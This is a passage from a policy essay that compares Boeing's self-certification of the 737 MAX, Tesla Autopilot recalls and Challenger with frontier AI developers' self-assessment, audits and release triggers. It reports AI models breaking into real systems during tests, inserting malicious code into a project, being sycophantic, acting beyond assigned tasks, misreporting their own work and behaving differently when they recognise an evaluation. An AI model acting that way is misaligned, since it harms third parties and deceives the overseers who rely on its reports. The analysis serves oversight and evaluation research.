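At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its capabilities encouraged them to trust it. Without comparable mileage figures, the counts don't show whether Autopilot crashes more often than people driving unaided.

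In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The update made attention warnings larger and, on two models, moved them higher on the screen. It checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and as they approached traffic lights or stop signs off highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. The update also let drivers choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With that setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering also switched off the speed control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver could tell that Autopilot had stopped.

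NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), 20 updated cars had already crashed in the same three ways, nine of them by hitting something ahead. NHTSA (2024) recorded no injuries in those crashes. When the agency's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the old and new software began issuing warnings. The single-pull setting was off by default on cars already sold, and drivers could change it while driving.

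Judging from twenty crashes whether the update helped requires knowing how far the updated cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without the update. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes partly redacted federal records of three more deadly crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. Knowing that a system was on is not enough to establish whether the driver was watching the road.

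## Delegated certification at Boeing and self-assessment by AI developers

An independent reviewer might have challenged Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to a faulty MCAS within four seconds. But the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the reviewing on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Mongan and Kohli's fifth lesson was that regulation may not be enough when the regulator hands its work to the company under review. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have even more control than Boeing had, because they mostly both write the rules and judge whether they have met them.

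### How delegation works

The FAA can't examine every part of a new airliner, so it shares the work of approving a design:

1. The FAA writes the safety regulations and settles which of them apply to the aircraft.
2. The manufacturer designs the aircraft and submits plans for showing that it complies.
3. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate.
4. For delegated findings, the manufacturer's ordinary engineers supply the evidence to a separate unit inside the company. Members of that unit decide whether it shows compliance.
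5. The FAA audits the unit and can take back any of its work.
6. The FAA issues the certificate.

Boeing's ODA unit is named after the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme. According to the travel blog View from the Wing, the unit's members legally represent the FAA, although Boeing employs them. A member who refuses to approve a design may delay an aircraft that Boeing wants to sell.

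Delegation can cover several kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, and an amended type certificate approves a new version of that design, such as the 737 MAX in 2017 or the 737-7, whose approval Boeing (2026) announced on 3 August. An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft and confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The fault in MCAS was in the design, so a finished 737 MAX would still have been dangerous even if an inspector had confirmed that it matched its approved design.

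After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing, for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in February 2022. The agency and Boeing began issuing them in alternate weeks under an arrangement that the FAA (2025) announced in September 2025. The FAA (2026) reports that both found comparable production quality, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

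That is reasonable evidence that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the government's, although they knew the FAA was comparing the two groups. It has little bearing on how well Boeing's staff judge a new design. Government inspection does not guarantee a sound aircraft either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and View from the Wing points out that the FAA itself was issuing the certificates when Boeing delivered that aircraft.

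An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, since two aircraft of the same design can differ if a worker leaves out a bolt. AI has no real counterpart to this certificate, because every copy of a frozen model is the same. Releasing a model is more like approving a design, the step where delegation failed on the 737 MAX.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the approval in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's unit, then added others that it had meant to keep. It also kept the safety documents on MCAS at first and delegated them later. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the plans, according to a later government audit cited in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing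 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Boeing's submissions to the FAA left out some of the most important facts about MCAS, including which signals it used and how much authority it had. The description was scattered over several documents, and Boeing did not update some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal papers. Some FAA staff may have had briefings on MCAS, but the review team could not establish what the briefings covered.

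The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500. The office had to audit the unit and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on members of the unit, and the FAA's own interviews had led to a similar finding. A member with a concern had to try to settle it inside the unit first. Boeing allowed direct contact with the FAA only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and the member then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. Even so, the review concluded that, with enough FAA involvement, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

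The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also criticised the structure of Boeing's ODA unit for not ensuring that members were independent enough. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and blamed "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

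These diagnoses call for different remedies. More staff and better information would help if the FAA had too little of both, but not if it was unwilling to challenge Boeing.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people who serve in an ODA unit, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The act also restricts delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. When the inspector general's report appeared two months later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) quoted its chair, Peter DeFazio, urging the FAA to implement the act "without delay". The FAA accepted all 14 of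 the inspector general's recommendations, but a federal tracking site still lists two as open, including one on how the rules for modified aircraft deal with new technology.

### How AI developers assess their own models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each follow a safety framework that the company wrote itself. Their procedures are roughly the same. The company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes a threshold for each. Its staff test a new model against those thresholds. If the model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Senior managers decide whether to release the model, and the company usually publishes a summary of the tests, called a system card.

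An AI developer that assesses its own model sets the standard, employs the testers, decides whether the model meets the standard, and acts on the result. In Boeing's case, the FAA set the standard and could take over the decision on whether an aircraft met it.

Outsiders also test some models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These tests depend on the developer's consent. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI, which calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, works through voluntary agreements.

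A developer can also leave an evaluator out. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, says the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had launched a model called Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a frontier release. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and Brinsa allows that the reason may not have been entirely the company's own.

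### Where the comparison with Boeing holds

The argument that frontier developers repeat Boeing's conflict of interest has three premises: the developer has the expertise, it gains from a favourable finding, and it controls what an overseer sees.

Most AI expertise is in companies. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. But an AI developer may know less about its model's flaws than Boeing knew about MCAS's. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS used one sensor at a time and could have told the FAA, but the AI developer could disclose everything it knew and still leave out the most dangerous flaw because nobody had found it.

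Anthropic had trouble interpreting its own models in 2026. In July it disclosed that several had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Brinsa recounts that the company at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed. Boeing's superior knowledge of its product was the main reason to delegate findings to it, but such knowledge is a weaker reason to rely on an AI developer's judgement.

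The second premise is harder to dispute. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that compete on speed and capability while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early. View from the Wing argues that Boeing has the strongest incentive of all to get safety right, because its failures cost it tens of billions of dollars. But Boeing had that incentive before the crashes too. A delay costs money immediately, while an accident is only a possibility, and other people bear much of the harm.

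Developers also control most of what outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues observe that the contracts that give outsiders confidential access are rarely public, and that the developer can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Some models are never released, and tests of a company's public products can't reveal the risks of those models.

Unlike the FAA's engineers, who depended on Boeing's documents, an AI evaluator with access to the model can run it and may discover behaviour that the developer did not disclose or know about.

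Even with the same evidence, an evaluator and a developer can reach different conclusions. Brinsa describes a test by AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. When Anthropic replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0% and 13%. Anthropic doubted that recognising the test explained the newer models' better behaviour. AISI thought it was unclear whether it did, since those models mentioned being evaluated far more often. Anthropic decides whether to release the next model, so in practice that decision rests on its own interpretation.

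### Who can refuse approval

The two arrangements differ mainly in who sets the standard and who can refuse approval. Boeing's unit applied public regulations, and the FAA could withhold the certificate that the aircraft needed to enter service. Frontier developers have largely written their own thresholds. No authority delegated this work to them, because none had the power to approve their models. The Boeing reviews mostly recommend better supervision of delegated work, which requires an authority that can supervise it.

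Public rules still left Boeing's staff some discretion. For one part of the aircraft's flight range, Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", a step worse than "major", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing also counted a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its range:

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}.$$

This meant the system itself could fail 1,000 times as often as the limit alone would allow. The one-in-1,000 figure came from FAA guidance, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review considered it meant for selecting flight tests and said this use was not standard practice.

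The reviewers could compare Boeing's calculation with published guidance and object to it, but someone reviewing an AI developer's framework can often check only whether the company followed it. A company that sets its danger threshold too high can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model.

Governments and developers have begun to change this. The table shows the main arrangements in late 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the last three.

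| Arrangement | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, test models, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, or face fines |
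| White House accord | Six technology companies signed it in September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor, on a voluntary basis |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to accept them | Outsiders with "employee-like access" would check whether the company follows its safety commitments |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the US House of Representatives, with OpenAI's backing | Would make embedded evaluators compulsory |
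| Industry standards body | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing it | Would test advanced models before deployment |

The EU's powers come closest to the FAA's, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. But the company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing it. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

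Embedded evaluators would address the FAA's main difficulty with MCAS, which was that the agency knew too little about the system, but they would not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she has in mind include measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the faults.

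Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the standards body in July 2026 and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. If AI developers could ignore the new body's findings or leave at will, it would lack the features that make FINRA effective.

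### The case for delegation

View from the Wing gives a good summary of the case for letting manufacturers certify their own work. It reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, and argues that the government would have to build "a second Boeing" to redo the company's work. FAA staff can do more good by examining the critical assumptions than by repeating routine checks. Delegation also dates to 1956, so the long improvement in airline safety happened under it.

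The covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. This record shows that delegation is compatible with a very high level of safety, but not how much delegation contributed, since pilot training, accident investigation and decades of revised rules also played a part. AI developers can't use this record to justify self-assessment, because they have no comparable set of rules and far less experience of what goes wrong.

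View from the Wing also doubts that the FAA would have rejected Boeing's assumptions if it had done the work itself. That is plausible for the assumptions about pilots, which the FAA's own guidance allowed. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review looked at the design as a whole and believed that FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. Its view is more convincing on the reliance on one sensor, because an experienced engineer could have spotted that in a clear description of the system.

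A regulator with few AI experts could delegate selectively. The developer could run the thousands of routine tests, while the regulator set the thresholds, kept some tests secret and made the final decision on the most dangerous capabilities. The FAA intended a similar division of work when it first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but it later delegated that review to Boeing. An AI regulator would therefore also need enough staff to keep making the decisions it had reserved for itself.

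### Whether paid auditors would be independent

Many proposals would have private auditors do the checking instead of a government agency. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to confidential information and to examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. They propose four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice and is their recommendation for frontier developers generally. At the second, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from it, though they also have the relevant experience.

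When a company pays its own auditor, the payment can recreate the conflict of interest that the audit was supposed to remove. Scholl gives the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency would not give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but strict ratings would have lost them customers immediately, while any penalty for lax ratings was years away and too small to threaten them.

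Scholl criticizes a plan by the non-profit Fathom under which government-licensed bodies would certify AI developers in return for some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach. He expects the licensed bodies to compete on speed and cost while doing only the minimum the government requires. The AI developers' customers might not object, because many of the people at risk from an unsafe model are not its buyers.

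Shopping around can defeat an audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If a developer can consult $k$ auditors and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that an unsafe model gets a pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^k.$$

With five auditors, that is 41%. Auditors who used similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes. This would lower the figure, but it would stay above 10% unless their errors were identical.

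Boeing could not choose its overseer in this way, because it had no alternative to the FAA. Its ODA staff were less independent than outside auditors in that Boeing employed them, but they answered to a regulator that could revoke their authority.

To address this danger, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent developers from choosing a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created after the collapse of the energy company Enron to inspect accounting firms. California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state.

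Scholl doubts that penalties will be large enough. He notes that the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but he points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their tests.

Giving up that competition may be worthwhile, because auditors who compete for developers' business have little reason to devise tests the developers might fail. A regulator could assign the auditor and charge the developer a fixed fee, so that the developer could not reward a favourable result. The regulator would need enough expertise of its own to recognise a poor audit.

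## Pressure to avoid pilot training, recertification and re-evaluation

An independent auditor can examine only the changes that a company has to submit. Boeing stood to gain a great deal if the 737 MAX counted as a small change to an aircraft already familiar to regulators and airlines. AI developers have a similar motive to treat a new model as a minor update, and they change their products far more often.

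### Why Boeing wanted pilots to skip the simulator

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to modify the 737 NG, the generation it was then building. It promised airlines that 737 NG pilots could fly the new version after "Level B" training, which is computer-based and involves no simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* shows how this promise affected the design.

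Airlines had good reason to want to avoid simulator training. As late as January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. At two pilots per four-hour session and five sessions a day, training them all on that simulator would take 420 days.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. The House Transportation Committee estimates that a simulator training requirement would therefore have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. That figure seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme said they were largely unaware of the contract, so it may not have influenced engineers directly.

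In May 2013 Michael Teal, chief project engineer of the Boeing 737 MAX, told senior colleagues to keep the extra pilot training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and listed a change connected with MCAS among the risks to that goal. Boeing staff met later that month to discuss MCAS, and an email about the meeting warned that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later described MCAS as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which the older 737 already had.

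Boeing's training target also discouraged safety features. The company had told all its customers that they would need no more than Level B training, and in 2014 an employee worried that new alerts might require more. Boeing also left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power to move the stabilizer. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA group that set training requirements did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. In 2015 one of its officials had warned that Level B training would probably be insufficient and listed six systems of concern, not including MCAS. In August 2016 the group provisionally settled on Level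 B.

In January 2020, after both crashes, Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

### How a series of changes can escape review

The FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to the type certificate it had issued for the original 737 in the 1960s. The changed-product rule determines which safety requirements such an aircraft must meet:

1. By default, a changed aircraft must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for approval.
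2. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer can use older requirements. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it makes the assumptions behind the earlier certification invalid.
3. Even after a significant change, older requirements can still apply to parts that the change does not affect. They can also apply where meeting the new ones would be impractical or would add little safety.
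4. If the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

There are sound reasons for the exceptions, because manufacturers would make fewer improvements, including safety improvements, if each one required them to recertify the whole aircraft. But the exception for impractical requirements let the MAX avoid part of a newer standard for crew alerts, and the crews in both crashes faced several alerts at once.

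The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification process worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effects. Larger engines changed the aircraft's handling, MCAS corrected it, and a later revision made MCAS more powerful. A reviewer could find each step reasonable without asking how a pilot would cope with all three together. The review recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

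### When a model's safety evidence lapses

The corresponding question for a learned component is how much it may change before earlier test results no longer apply. Counting changed parameters is not a reliable way to decide, because retraining can alter every parameter slightly with little effect on behaviour, and a small amount of training can undo a safeguard. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed much of its safety training.

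Regulators and developers have therefore chosen other triggers:

| Rule or policy | Applies to | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | A "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models, if the developer signs | Reasonable grounds to think that a change or new evidence has undermined the case for accepting the risks; for a signatory's leading models, usually six months at most |
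| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules | Medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved a plan for it in advance |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | OpenAI's models | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use an existing one, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
| Anthropic's policy before its 2026 revision | Anthropic's models | A fourfold rise in "effective compute" since the last full assessment, or six months of accumulated improvements |

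The FDA has the most precise answer, a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still found 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer can then make that change without a new application. This suits a device with one narrow purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could not list all the behaviours that retraining might alter.

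The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. Its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody knows how broadly providers will try to define "planned". The code of practice is stricter about timing, because a company has to update its report to the European Commission before it releases a deliberate change that undermines the safety case. The company still makes the first judgement about whether the change is important enough to require an update.

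OpenAI's trigger for updates is partly circular, because the company has to test an update to learn whether the model's capabilities have grown unexpectedly. The trigger also gives OpenAI a reason to dispute how a model is classified, as Boeing disputed whether MCAS was new. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, since OpenAI already had more capable models, but the classification let the company avoid publishing a safety report. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

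Anthropic's older trigger dealt with the problem of small changes. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Suppose each update multiplies it by 1.3. After $n$ updates the total increase is

$$1.3^n, \quad\text{which gives } 1.3^5 \approx 3.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.3^6 \approx 4.8.$$

The sixth update crosses the fourfold threshold because Anthropic measured from the last model it had fully assessed. A company that compared each version only with the one before would see a 1.3-fold increase every time and never reach the threshold. Measuring from a fixed starting point would also help with an aircraft that changes over several generations. But the method works only for properties that someone measures. Effective compute is a guide to capability and is little help in judging whether a model has become less honest.

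Safety evidence can also lapse when the model stays the same, because the mix of inputs may change. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) therefore recommends drift monitoring, which compares the inputs and outputs in service with those seen in training. It finds that practical guidance for this stage is still vague or leaves much to developers and operators. It notes that the FAA separates "learned AI", which finishes training before use, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting in service and needs extra oversight. A chatbot that its developer retrains every few months falls between the two, because each version is frozen but the product keeps changing.

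### Why cheap changes create a different pressure

Changing an aircraft is expensive, so Boeing had an incentive to change as little as possible or to make the changes look small. AI models are cheaper to change, and competitors release new ones every few weeks, so an AI developer has an incentive to change its models often and spend less time testing each version. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. A company that released a model every four weeks and tested each for six months would have at least six versions in testing at once.

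Frequent releases and shorter tests multiply each other's effects. If a company makes $N$ updates a year, each has a chance $q$ of containing a serious fault, and tests catch a share $c$ of those faults, then the expected number that reach users each year is

$$N q\,(1-c).$$

If a system gets one update a year, each update has a 5% chance of containing a fault, and tests catch 90% of faults, the expected number of missed faults is 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. With twelve updates a year, the same chance of a fault in each, and shorter tests that catch 70%, it is 0.18 a year, or one every five or six years. Small updates may be less likely to contain a serious fault, which would reduce the gap.

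There is some evidence that developers have shortened their tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its latest models when they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can run the same questions faster, so the number of days is a weak measure of quality, but automation can't easily replace the time experts need to think of new questions.

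Longer study can change the conclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI believed that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met this threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a routine update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

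OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. For each one, staff often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that. This time the adjustments included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

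The combination of harmless-looking changes resembles the 737 MAX, but the Joint Authorities' remedy would not have been enough here, because OpenAI did evaluate the combined model and the results were good. It had no test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, and researchers were studying related problems, but none of that work was part of the release process. The company's formal safety checks dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It used measures of deception and false statements mainly to track progress, and a bad result on them would not directly have stopped a launch.

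Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But a small group of users had tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and seemed to like it, so OpenAI decided to go ahead. This kind of test is poor evidence about flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered will rate a flattering model highly.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and concluded that no launch is small. Boeing also left pilots unaware that their aircraft had changed, but it did so by deliberately leaving MCAS out of the manual.

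Models are easy to change, so OpenAI could also repair the fault quickly. It knew there was a problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Boeing was still preparing a software repair for MCAS when the second aircraft crashed, more than four months after the first. Quick repair helps only with harms that an AI developer notices quickly and can reverse, and restoring an old model would not reverse a cyberattack.

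### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which is strong evidence that tests can still stop a launch. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

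OpenAI held back a model that was better in some respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The persistence probably contributes to the risk, since a model that keeps trying to finish a task is more likely to find a way that its user did not permit. A release process that measured only completed tasks would have counted this persistence as an improvement.

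The decision is weaker evidence about what a developer would do under greater pressure. OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. A company that expects another version within weeks loses much less by discarding one than Boeing would have lost by abandoning the MAX. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could have lowered it.

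The replacement came quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, had tested it beforehand. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the schedule:

- SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent its first findings on 30 October.
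- OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November.
- SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, though earlier models had tended to refuse them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so the filters would have compensated for the weakness. Still, an update had weakened one layer of protection, and SecureBio was able to detect this in only a few days of testing because it already had a benchmark for that behaviour and results from earlier models.

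Other regressions remained at release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that the company adjusted the model's refusals after its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, had declined. OpenAI also acknowledges there that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the version it replaced, to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1, though GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect.

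## Whether organisational drift carries over to AI developers

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra despite its less complete reports may have been reasonable. Over many releases, though, an organisation can get used to flaws it would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published 1996).

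### What Vaughan found at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights. The night before the launch they recommended against flying, because the forecast was below freezing. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

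A presidential commission and the press concluded that managers had broken the rules. Vaughan suspected the same at first but found that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told an interviewer in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. In what sociologists call the amoral calculator model, people deliberately break rules after weighing the benefits against the costs. In Vaughan's account, nobody did this. Engineers and managers had together come to regard damaged seals as normal, and the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

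Over a period of years, NASA came to see the problem with the shuttle's seals as an acceptable risk. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty to protect the seals, and how their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. The language also softened. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* contrasts "a no-go below 53°F" with a later phrase, "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness", which describes a tendency and drops the limit that would have stopped the launch.

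The flight record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and by the $3/n$ rule, 24 flights without a loss exclude only loss rates above about 12%. None of those 24 launches had taken place in such cold weather.

The successful flights also shifted the burden of proof. Engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. This matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever carries the burden then loses. Thiokol's engineers had too little data on cold launches to persuade NASA's managers, but the same data could not have shown that the launch was safe.

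### Four mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes, and identify four mechanisms that they also see at AI companies.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI, this pressure comes from competition among a handful of developers and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who argue for caution. They support this mostly with general writing on AI races, including a mathematical model from 2016 and a book from 2014, rather than records of release decisions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is one decision that favoured caution.

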